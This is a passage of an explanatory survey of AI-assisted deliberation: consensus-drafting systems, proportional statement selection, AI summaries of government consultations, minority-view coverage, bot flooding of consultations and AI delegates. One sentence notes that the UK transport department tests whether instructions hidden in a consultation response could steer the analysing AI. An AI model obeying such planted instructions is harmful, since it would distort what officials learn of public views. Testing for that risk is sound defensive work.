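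The list of candidate statements is a less visible source of unfairness. The 2024 system prevented exact repeats among its drafts but did nothing else to make them diverse. If all 16 drafts favour lowering the voting age and differ only in the conditions they attach, no voting rule can choose a statement against it. Tessler and colleagues think the drafts as a set should reflect the range of opinion in the group, while individual drafts offer different compromises.

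The rule for combining the rankings is the easiest part to inspect, since a convener can publish it and anyone can recalculate the result. Tessler and colleagues note that a different rule could give minorities more influence. But the choice of welfare function mattered little in 2022, so a convener who wants to protect a minority should probably look at the list of drafts before adjusting the rule.

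### Merging groups in layers

A city might want a statement from a thousand residents instead of five. Recent language models can read a thousand opinions at once, but nobody could easily check whether the statement was faithful to them. Tessler and colleagues also warn that seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce a short, bland statement.

Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers, an idea they leave for future research and did not test. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the Habermas Machine would write a statement for each table. It would then merge the statements of ten tables at a time into ten cluster statements, and merge those into one. Residents could inspect the text at every layer and see where a point had been dropped. The tables would be twice the size of the largest groups in the 2024 experiments.

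Merging statements in layers could distort the result. If each merger simply followed the majority, 216 people out of 1,000 could determine the final statement, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A minority of 400 people spread evenly, four to a table, would be outvoted at every table. Mergers that gave every minority its proportional weight would avoid this, and the Habermas Machine came close to that in single groups. It is unknown whether it would do so when merging statements that are already compromises.

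Whoever assigns people to tables would also have some influence over the result. Random seating would stop them from deliberately packing tables, but it would scatter a small group with a shared problem, such as the residents by the river, and leave most of them alone among people with other concerns. In a trial, researchers could ask members of small groups whether a layered statement or a single statement drafted from all the opinions represented them better.

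### Searching for a fair statement

The Habermas Machine writes complete drafts and then holds an election among them. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) argue that this leaves the language model with a lot of hidden influence over the options. They propose applying a fairness rule while the model writes the text.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible statements form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. Blair and Larson give a model one participant's opinion and measure how likely the model is to follow each branch. They use the probability it assigns to a whole statement to estimate how well that statement suits the participant.

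One of their methods produces a lottery over statements. It chooses the lottery with the highest Nash product of the participants' expected scores. Suppose six people care only about statement X and four care only about statement Y. If X has probability q, the product is proportional to q⁶ × (1 − q)⁴, which is highest when q is 0.6, so each side gets its statement with a probability equal to its share of the group.

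This lottery is proven to be in what economists call the core, which means that no subgroup could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to other statements, and make one member better off without making another member worse off. A lottery that always chose X would fail this test, because the four supporters of Y could use their 40% share to get Y some of the time instead of never.

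The guarantee applies to the chances before the draw. The draw gives the group one statement, and in this example there is a 40% probability that most members get nothing they wanted. The number of possible statements also grows so quickly with length that the method has to work with a restricted set. The guarantee then covers only statements in that set, and Blair and Larson prove that the restriction can exclude options far better for everyone.

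One way to write a single statement for a group is to search for the one that scores highest for the worst-represented person. A version called beam search keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step and extends them, but it is not guaranteed to find the fairest statement.

In a test on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, Blair and Larson measured how unlikely each final statement was according to the model representing the worst-served participant. Lower scores are better. Beam search scored 2.9 on average. Picking the best of four ordinary drafts scored 6.4, a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same language model scored 9.7, and the original Habermas Machine scored 15.7.

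These figures greatly favour beam search, which selected text by the same kind of score that the test used. The original Habermas Machine's statements came from a different language model, so they would probably have scored as less predictable whatever their content. Predictable text also scores well even if it has little substance. No people rated the statements, and in a separate check with 42 people, the model's scores correlated only fairly weakly with how much participants agreed with each statement. The method has the advantage of making its fairness rule explicit, but a trial with real participants is needed to show whether they notice the difference. Blair and Larson advise treating the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

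### Should agreement be the aim?

All of these systems look for a text that people will accept. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that this approach misunderstands deliberation, and Habermas in particular. On this reading, Habermas thinks people should enter a discussion open to agreement but need not reach it, and any conclusion they do reach should stay open to challenge. The Habermas Machine succeeds only if it produces an agreed text. It also keeps participants apart, so they can change their minds in response to a machine's statement but not to each other's arguments.

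In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but raises similar doubts about what kind of agreement such a system produces and whose moral views it includes. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) interprets Volpe as saying that pursuing consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves.

An example from the 2022 system shows what the critics fear. Bakker and colleagues picked it at random from the questions that had divided a group. Three people wrote about speed limits. One wanted lower limits in general, to reduce pollution and deaths, one wanted some lower limits in built-up areas, and one was mostly content. The AI's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," and then recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel and pollution. A council reading it would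 not learn that two of the three people had asked for lower limits. A round of critiques might have restored that request, but the 2022 system did not have one.

The developers have replied to this kind of criticism in general terms. They say a group statement need not express a single view, and people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. In the 2026 paper they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of the conversation, which could include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They regard the output as a proposal that people can criticise or reject. They also accept that private mediation builds less trust and empathy than meeting face to face, but think it may free participants to say what they really believe.

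This reply is convincing about what the technology could do. The design allows a statement to report a disagreement, and a citizens' assembly could use the tool for one stage and talk during the others. But the system's training rewards predicted agreement, so it will report a disagreement only when doing so makes the text more popular. Conveners could explicitly ask for disputed points and publish the share of people who rejected the final statement. Palomo Hernández also objects that an AI and its designers set the questions, but concedes that participants could choose their own.

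Zaghouani goes further, proposing that each draft include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved and that software link every clause to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the software would remove a contribution, write the clause again and see whether the wording changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and those whose views were underrepresented would get extra challenges. People would have to ratify the final text and could veto it. To choose between drafts, the system would weigh each draft's predicted endorsement against how well it covered the main views and how many important criticisms it left out. Zaghouani has not yet tested the proposal. Someone would still have to set the weights, within limits that facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on before the discussion started.

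## Choosing several statements that represent everyone in proportion

Some disagreements remain however well a mediator drafts a statement. Imagine that 60 of 100 residents want to close a street to cars, 20 want to leave it open, and 20 want to allow only buses. A single statement written to win wide agreement could hide this split from the council, as the statement on speed limits hid requests for lower limits. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) observes that tools for policy decisions still tend to deliver a single consensus outcome, and presents a tool that reports a failure to agree as a result in its own right. But the tool's debaters are AI agents playing the affected groups, so a convener would still need a way to report what real participants think.

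One way is to publish a short list of statements. If the list has five statements for 100 residents, each stands for 20 people, so the bloc of 60 can claim three and each bloc of 20 can claim one. Picking the five most popular statements would have given all five to the bloc of 60. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that ordinary AI summaries cover minority opinions less well than others, so they are not a safe substitute either.

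The idea resembles the way some parliaments give parties seats in proportion to their votes. Parties exist before the election, but here the software has to find the blocs and write the statements.

### Two queries

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, set out a method for choosing statements that represent a group in proportion. Researchers can prove that a voting rule is fair, but usually only for a fixed set of options. This method uses a language model to write new options, and little can be proved about what a model will write. Fish and colleagues therefore assume that the model can answer two kinds of query perfectly, prove what follows, and then measure how close a real model comes.

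The discriminative query takes one person and one statement and returns the rating that person would give it. The generative query takes a set of people and a number r and returns, out of all possible statements, the one whose r-th best rating in the set is highest. With 100 people and r = 20, it finds a statement that at least 20 people would like as much as possible, regardless of what the other 80 think. Setting r to 100 would produce something everyone can tolerate, much like the maximin rule, and setting it to 1 would please one person perfectly.

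### What the guarantee requires

Fish and colleagues call their standard balanced justified representation. Take n people and a list of k statements. The list meets the standard if there is some way to assign every person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement α and rating θ satisfy all three of these conditions:

- S contains at least n/k people.
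- Every member of S rates α at θ or higher.
- Every member of S rates their own assigned statement below θ.

A group large enough to fill a place on the list must not be able to name a missing statement that meets a standard that none of their own statements meet, even if nobody has written the missing statement yet.

The street example shows how this produces proportional lists. If the list had only two statements in favour of closure, at most 40 of the 60 supporters could be assigned one. The other 20 would be assigned statements they disliked, and they are enough people to object. Without the equal assignment, a list with one statement for the 60 and two for each bloc of 20 would pass, because everyone could have a statement they liked.

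Without the common bar θ, the standard can be impossible to meet. It would rule out any list for which a large enough group would all prefer another statement, whatever their ratings. Suppose three people's favourites are x, y and z. The first person's second choice is z, the second person's is x, and the third person's is y, and each dislikes the remaining statement. If the list includes only x, the second and third people would both prefer y. If it includes only y or only z, a different pair would prefer another statement. Fish and colleagues combine two such trios, each with its own three statements, and allow only three statements on the list. At least one trio then gets no more than one of its statements, so every possible list fails the stronger standard. Their weaker standard avoids this problem but allows some lists that a whole group would like to change.

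### Building the list round by round

With 100 people and five places, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The software asks for the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among all 100 people. It adds this statement to the list, predicts everyone's rating of it, and sets aside the 20 people who like it most.
2. It repeats the step with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, then with 40.
3. For the last 20, it asks for the statement that the least satisfied of them would rate as highly as possible.

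The people in the final round may have little in common, since they are whoever the earlier rounds left behind.

To prove that this meets the standard, suppose it failed, so that 20 people would all give some missing statement at least a 5 and all rate their own statements below 5. At the start of the round in which the software set aside the first of them, all 20 were still waiting, so the missing statement was available with a 20th-best rating of at least 5. The software chose the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so that statement's 20th-best rating was also at least 5, and everyone set aside in that round gave it at least a 5. That includes the first of the 20, which contradicts the assumption that they all rated their own statements below 5.

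The proof also shows that the guarantee is weak for a bloc of exactly 20, because it rules out only the case in which *every* member is badly served. If one supporter of the bus plan also loves a closure statement and leaves in the first round, the other 19 are too few to have a claim of their own.

The first query has to cover all 100 people, which becomes a problem when there are 100,000. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query can cover only an eighth of the participants, no method can guarantee the standard in every case without an enormous number of queries. The proof relies on contrived cases, with a separate statement for almost every small set of people. When opinions have more structure, random samples are enough. The required sample size depends on the complexity of opinion and the length of the list, but not on the number of participants. It grows roughly with the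 fourth power of the list's length, so doubling the number of statements could require a sample 16 times as large.

### The abortion trial

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to answer the queries. To predict how a person would rate a statement, the model was given the person's written answers and their ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). When two actual ratings differed, it predicted their order correctly 86.7% of the time.

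Writing statements was harder. GPT-4o was poor at finding people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering software to group people and had the model write a statement for each group. In a separate test with random groups of four, they compared one AI statement with the members' own four statements, scoring each by the rating from its least satisfied member. The AI statement scored highest 61% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. These ratings were the model's predictions rather than people's own.

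In August 2024, 100 Americans, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 vote, described their views on abortion, and the software turned their answers into five statements. A new sample of 100 then rated these statements and five others, which GPT-4o had written when given all the answers and asked for a list. For each list, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that people's average rating of their assigned statement was as high as possible.

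| | Five statements from the algorithm | Five statements from a direct request |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group found with a shared objection | 5 people | 9 people |

With the algorithm, 84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. That is impressive for a subject as divisive as abortion, but 78 felt that way with the direct request, so most of the success did not depend on the algorithm. The last row of the table is also encouraging, because it would take 20 people to break the guarantee. But the researchers looked only for objections based on the five statements in the other list, and a different statement might have united a larger group.

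A politician would learn more from the algorithm's list about how many people held each view, but might prefer the list from the direct request for finding out which views existed. Three of the algorithm's statements were nearly identical arguments for legal abortion, one was for making it illegal in most cases, and one was for allowing it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. This matched the first sample well, because about 60 of its members favoured broad legality. About eight members preferred to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but none of the algorithm's statements expressed that position. The direct request produced one statement about time limits and another in favour of a total ban.

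Neither list shows what the law should be. Each of the 84 people judged the statement that suited them, and people can feel well represented by a party that loses every vote. The 20 people assigned to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three statements in favour of it. A legislature can't enact all five statements, and the trial gave no evidence that people would accept a law based on someone else's.

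### Word limits and imperfect answers

A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), made the method more practical, partly by replacing the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Boehmer and colleagues said in a talk that x% of the users control about x% of the words. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, and a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. In a group split nine to one, the majority's view would take up 90% of the text, however many statements that required.

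The follow-up also allows for wrong answers. Suppose predicted ratings can be off by up to β points, and the model's statements can fall short of the best possible rating by up to δ points. Suppose also that these statements attract at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would, and that the model effectively searches only up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. The guarantee is then weaker. To have a claim, a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and its members must rate their own statements more than 2β + δ points below the common bar.

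For example, if β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1, a group that used to need 20 members now needs 25. On a six-point scale, the guarantee would still hold even if they all gave a missing statement the top score and their own statements a 4. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general against these rating errors. β limits the *worst* error for any person and statement, whereas the 0.93 points in the abortion trial was an average. With errors that large, the theory guarantees very little, and most of the case for the method rests on how it performs.

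Boehmer and colleagues tested their version, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews (two about birth control and one about a weight-loss drug) and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with two direct requests to GPT-4o, a clustering method, and a version limited to five statements of any length. PROSE had the highest average score in all four tests, and 14 of the 16 differences between PROSE and the alternatives were statistically significant. In Bowling Green, PROSE averaged 3.54 on a 1-to-6 scale, while the alternatives averaged 2.54 to 3.06.

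GPT-4o both wrote and scored these statements, using a different prompt for scoring, and no resident or patient rated them. The researchers checked the scoring prompt against real votes from Bowling Green. For 84% of 51 participants, it gave higher average scores to comments they had supported than to ones they had opposed. The scores are therefore informative, but a trial with people could still rank the methods differently. The scores were also modest, since a 3 means a statement captures most of a person's points with some omissions.

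A word limit can favor vague statements, as the Bowling Green list shows. Six of its 19 statements are about traffic, and several say little more than that traffic needs fixing, whereas the clustering method's list included a request for a traffic circle at a particular park. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are fragmented. A short slogan can use up part of a bloc's support early, leaving too few people to support a longer, more useful statement later. One entry, "Fund arts education now", is four words long, which is exactly one resident's share of the word limit.

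### When the model misjudges one group

The error figures so far are averages, and errors may be larger for some groups than for others. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models' answers for particular groups were worse than giving every group the survey's average answer. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a model's errors grew as the target group became more specific, and generally as it became rarer.

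These studies asked models to speak for types of people. Fish and colleagues gave the model each person's own words and ratings, which should help a good deal. But a model that is accurate on average may still be wrong about particular groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), simulated votes had small errors overall but were off by 10 points or more for particular groups, and running the model repeatedly did not fix this.

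The same error rate can also hurt small groups more than large ones. If the model misses a quarter of the supporters of each position on the street, the bloc of 60 is counted as 45 people and can still claim two statements, while a bloc of 20 is counted as 15 and can claim none.

Proportional representation may be harder to achieve with longer lists. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, used a similar guarantee to choose which simulated people a chatbot should consult before answering a contentious question. As they increased the number of people chosen from three to ten, their method met the guarantee less often. They suspect this is because longer lists entitle smaller groups to a place, and prediction errors matter more for those groups.

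Participants could catch some of these failures. Fish and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes cases people should vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's list, and that the convener should adopt the list only if no participant's statement shows that it breaks its guarantee. This check works only if someone has written the missing statement and enough people read it.

### Blocs too small for a place

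When five statements are chosen to represent 100 people, a group needs 20 members to have a claim to one, so a group of 19 has no claim even if the predictions are perfect. In an example from Kraiczy and colleagues, about 80% of simulated Americans agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics. With only four statements, a group needed 25% of the population to have a claim, so the guarantee did not require a dissenting view. Two simpler methods did include one, but they failed the test because this left the majority a place short. Whoever sets the number of statements can therefore decide whether a fifth of the public is represented at all.

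The ten residents by the river would need a list of ten statements to be entitled to one. Limiting the total words instead of the number of statements would treat them better, because they could use their tenth of the text for a short sentence about floods. Both versions count only participants, so they ignore how much the residents stand to lose, and an organised group that brings 20 extra people to a process of this size can gain about one more statement. A convener could partly make up for this by publishing the statements that narrowly missed a place, with the number of people who supported each.

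### From a list to a decision

Boehmer and colleagues intend their lists to inform decisions, not automate them. A council that needs a single text needs another rule. Chooi and Gölz (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose one based on an older idea, the proportional veto core. Roughly, a fifth of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than four-fifths of the alternatives to it. A larger group can block a statement with fewer such alternatives. The rule protects minorities from the statements they like least, but tests so far have used only synthetic preferences.

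Asking people to vote for their favourite statement on the list would be a poor way to choose a single winner. A perfectly proportional list of five would split the vote evenly, with 20 votes each. In the abortion trial, the three similar statements could have split the majority's vote, letting the statement against most abortions win with just over a fifth of the total. A council that wants to vote on such a list should first merge the near-duplicates, or use a method such as Schulze, in which similar statements don't split the vote.

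## Summarising thousands of written responses

Governments usually ask the public to send written responses rather than rate one another's statements. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds Consult. Someone has to turn these responses into a report, and the minister who makes the decision will probably read only the report.

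### Where a view can disappear

Analysts traditionally read a sample of the responses, draw up a list of themes, mark which themes each response mentions, and count them. AI tools work in much the same way. The table shows the main steps in Consult, based on the Incubator's account and on DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Suppose a council wants to close a road to cars and receives 5,000 responses, 50 of which warn that ambulances would take longer to reach a care home.

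| Step | What happens | How the ambulance point could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Extract themes | A language model reads the responses in batches and lists the themes in each batch | The model overlooks a point that comes up only once in a batch |
| Merge themes | The model combines similar themes and rewords them neutrally | "Ambulance delays" becomes part of "traffic and access" |
| Check themes | Officials add, edit or delete themes | An official deletes it as a minor point |
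| Assign responses | The model matches each response to themes on the list | The model takes a warning about ambulances for a complaint about congestion |
| Count and report | Software adds up the matches, and officials write about the main themes | Officials leave out a theme that only 1% of responses mention |

Losses in the early steps do the most damage. Misassigning one response changes a count by one, but if a theme never reaches the list, all 50 responses that raised it are lost. Respondents could spot the omission if they could trace what happened to their input, but officials have to rely on reading a sample.

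The Department for Transport gives its officials a calculator for deciding how many responses to read. In one example with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, it recommends reading 120. This assumes that at least 5% of responses mention each theme. A point made in 1% of responses has about a 30% chance of not appearing in such a sample. The department's software searches separately for rare points that might matter for policy, which should help, but an official can still delete them.

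### How well the tools find themes

The department runs about 55 consultations a year. It built its Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool runs Google's Gemini models over the responses several times, shuffling the order each time, and pools the themes they find. Officials then read their sample and edit the list. Finally, the tool runs the models several times to identify which themes each response mentions, and settles the answer by a vote across the runs.

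The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's themes with lists of themes that people wrote without seeing the tool's output. Across 11 questions, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes on the human lists, or 75%, with a range of 57% to 85% for individual questions. In live consultations, it found 90% of the main themes on the final lists.

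Officials made the final lists by editing the tool's own, which makes the 90% figure less impressive. A theme that both the tool and the officials overlooked could not count as missing. The department acknowledges that seeing the tool's list first may influence people. In the first test, half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists, but some of those may have been real themes that people had missed.

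Assigning responses to themes is partly a matter of judgement, so the department compared how well the tool agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other. The results were generally similar, but most of the people were trained crowd-workers. On the one question where two of the department's own researchers worked without seeing the tool's answers, they agreed with each other more (0.77) than the tool agreed with them (0.60), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That comparison used only 50 responses.

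### What the Consult figures mean

The Incubator's evaluation was much larger, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses to a 2025 consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical answers 65% of the time. The Incubator concluded that Consult's themes matched the reviewers' choices more closely than the reviewers' choices matched each other.

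The design made this result likely, because the reviewers all started from Consult's answers. Suppose two reviewers each keep 80% of those answers, choose independently which ones to change, and make different changes. Each matches Consult 80% of the time, but they match each other only 64% of the time. Consult would have the higher agreement rate even if its answers were mediocre and the reviewers, whose median review took 19 seconds, were in a hurry.

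The changes reviewers made are more informative. They added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so in their judgment Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. They also marked 4.5% of responses, about 3,200, as making a point that no listed theme covered. This suggests, as the Incubator says, that the list had no very common gaps, but the theme counts would still leave out points raised in thousands of responses.

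Neither team found that its tool treated particular groups worse, though both tests were narrow. The transport department looked at three questions answered by about 1,200 people recruited online. Its tool assigned themes with similar accuracy across groups, and slightly more accurately for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white ones. But only 11 respondents were 70 or older and only seven had no formal qualifications, and the department did not test whether the theme list left out some groups' concerns. The Incubator tested this indirectly. Reviewers found no suitable theme for 4.41% of responses from people with a disability or health condition and 4.39% of those from people without one, which is reassuring, but only about disability and health conditions in that consultation.

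The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking averaged less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult could match either group. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

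The savings are still large, and the software processes every response, whereas human analysts sometimes read only a sample when a consultation is very big. But DSIT mentions legal concerns about whether AI analysis counts as properly reading and considering every response. In the water review, experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups (Independent Water Commission, 2025). That was sensible for technical documents, but it made an unusual point more likely to be noticed if it came from an organisation than from a member of the public.

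### Minority views in written summaries

Some conveners ask a model to summarise the responses in prose without counting them, which makes it easier for a view to be left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, first posted in October 2025, introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring this. The researchers collected 300 opinions on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping and tariffs. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged an AI summary, including how well it represented them. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these judgements and used it to compare 18 language models.

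The best model scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the worst scored 0.55, so changing models would not help much. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every model did worse at representing the people who said yes. The gap was as large as 0.08 on the question about tariffs, or about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale people had used. It was about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives.

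In a second test, software picked out opinions with unusual content, such as one person's claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap. The two tests mostly identified different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many people who felt they were in a minority held fairly common views, and people with unusual arguments often did not realise their arguments were unusual. A convener who only asks participants whether they hold a minority view would therefore miss many of the opinions that summaries cover badly.

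The gaps are consistent but modest. Their exact size is uncertain because they come from the trained model's predictions, which matched human judgements only moderately well.

### Letting AI check AI

A cheap safeguard would be to ask a second model whether a summary represents everyone. To test this, the DeliberationBank researchers gave general-purpose models the same opinions and summaries that the human judges saw and asked for the same ratings. The correlation with people's ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. At 0.4, the models' ratings account for only about 16% of the variation in people's.

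Human ratings vary for reasons no judge could predict, so even an excellent judge would fall short of 1. The specially trained model reached about 0.48. Still, a good score from a general-purpose model is weak evidence that people would feel represented.

AI checks can work better on narrower questions. The transport department used a model to decide whether two differently worded themes meant the same thing, having first tested it against human decisions, where it scored 0.8 out of 1. That is much easier than deciding whether a stranger would recognise their own view in a summary. A convener who wants to use AI for checking should first compare its results with the judgements of real participants, including some with minority views.

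### Speaking order, language and party

Language models may use some parts of a long text more than others, so a summary could favour people whose responses come first. The DeliberationBank researchers tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no consistent effect of order.

Speaking order affected how well AI summaries of parliamentary debates represented each speaker. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and software compared the result with the original speech. Two Claude models favoured early speakers. The smaller models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. Speaking order had the least effect on GPT-5's summaries.

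The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. If 40 people make the same short comment, a summary can cover it wherever the copies appear in the list. But a parliamentary summary has to connect each position to a named speaker, so missing one speech leaves out that speaker.

Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of this gap may come from errors in the translations or in the comparison software. Most of the models covered left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly by including more of what their members said rather than by misrepresenting other parties. The analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for the length or style of speeches, so party politics may not fully explain the difference in coverage.

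Cunningham and his colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the order bias, but having them work in stages greatly reduced it. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, including the issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from those. The staged method did not fix the language or party gaps. With Phi-4, the party gap became measurable only under this method, because the ordinary summaries had left out so many speakers from every party.

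### Flooding

Even a fair summary will mislead if one interest has written most of the responses. Flooding means submitting so many responses that they distort the apparent balance of opinion. Tobacco companies have done this through mass recruitment and postcards, according to researchers quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), and software makes it much cheaper.

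In October 2023, the British government consulted on restricting disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. Officials identified 90,835 of them as machine-generated. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, all but two of these chose the same option opposing restrictions. After officials removed the machine-generated responses, 79.6% of the rest supported the restrictions. If they had counted every response, support would have been roughly 19%. Researchers suspected a coordinated campaign but could not establish who was behind it.

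The fakes were easy to catch because they came in rapid bursts from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording. A current language model could write 90,000 different responses, each with its own invented personal story. Such responses could add themes to the list or push genuine ones down it. The transport department is also testing the risk that someone could hide instructions to the AI inside a response.

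| Defence | What it prevents | What can still get through | Cost in privacy or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submission per verified person | One operator posing as thousands of people | Real people whom an organised group recruits | People must prove who they are, and some will not or cannot |
| Duplicate detection | Copied text and bursts from a few addresses | Varied text sent through many addresses | Officials must keep technical data, and may reject people who share an address or a template |
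| Reporting arguments instead of counts | Gaining influence through sheer numbers | Many invented arguments | No identity check, but officials learn less about how common a problem is |

Identity checks are the strongest protection against fake respondents, but they could seriously deter people from responding to a consultation like the one on disability benefits. Someone who depends on a department for income may not want to criticise it under their own name. An independent body could confirm that each respondent is real without giving the department their names, though this would still exclude people without suitable documents or internet access.

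Duplicate detection requires no extra effort from respondents, so it makes sense as a first filter. But fake responses can be hard to tell from ordinary campaigning. In the water review, 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage, and 970 of those used a single template. Signing a template is a legitimate way to take part, especially for people with little time. The Commission merged campaign answers with the rest where the questions matched, noted where this had greatly increased the numbers, and described the other campaign responses separately. This seems better than deleting campaign responses or presenting them as thousands of independent opinions.

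Reporting arguments instead of counts has the fewest drawbacks for respondents. It also suits the evidence, because people choose whether to respond, so even an accurate count does not show what the public thinks. In its guidance, the transport department already prefers phrases such as "a dominant view" to exact percentages. Its tool gives a margin of error for each theme, but this covers only chance variation between samples of responses, not errors from misreading answers or from who chose to respond. A convener who needs to know how common a view is can survey a random sample of the population, where sending extra responses cannot affect the result.

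## AI agents that take part on a person's behalf

Surveys and consultations depend on people finding time to answer. An AI delegate could save them much of that time by learning their views and then writing, ranking or voting for them when they are absent. Unlike the AI agents in the tangram game, a delegate acts in a particular person's name.

### Models that voted on food donations

In "virtual democracy", an idea older than today's chatbots, software learns a model of each person's preferences, and the models vote whenever a decision comes up. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, designed such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Staff dispatchers chose a charity for each donation, and one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever charity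 was convenient, and a fifth of the charities ended up with 70% of the donations.

The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the staff, donors, charities and volunteers. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation, given facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last delivery. Software then fitted a formula to each person's choices:

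score = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + …

In later sessions, the fifteen remaining participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with the learned formula. Ten kept the learned formula and five preferred their own rule. On 50 new questions, the learned formulas matched people's answers between 56% and 94% of the time, so some people had much better delegates than others.

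For each donation, every model ranks the eligible charities, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, the first-ranked option earns m − 1 points, the second earns m − 2, and so on down to zero. If one model ranks three charities a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b wins with three points, while a gets two and c gets one. A dispatcher sees the top twelve charities and makes the final choice.

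The participants wanted unequal votes. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the non-profit's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the vote, roughly five times each charity's share. The participants reasoned, sensibly, that staff knew the whole operation, but this gave the convener nearly half the vote. The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely knew how the food reached them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so charity workers spoke for them.

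When the researchers reran 1,760 past donations through the system, the less-favoured half of the charities received about 20% of the food deliveries instead of about 5%, and the typical trip was slightly shorter. That is a good result for a simulation, but the simulation could not test whether each charity would have accepted the food.

The voting does not seem to have lasted. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that 412 Food Rescue uses, later released a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of a partnership with Lee. It removes charities that are closed or can't take the food, then prioritizes those that are nearby or have waited longest. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes these factors but does not mention personal models. Researchers still refer to the original design. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests it as one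 way to govern AI systems with many contributors, but does not test it.

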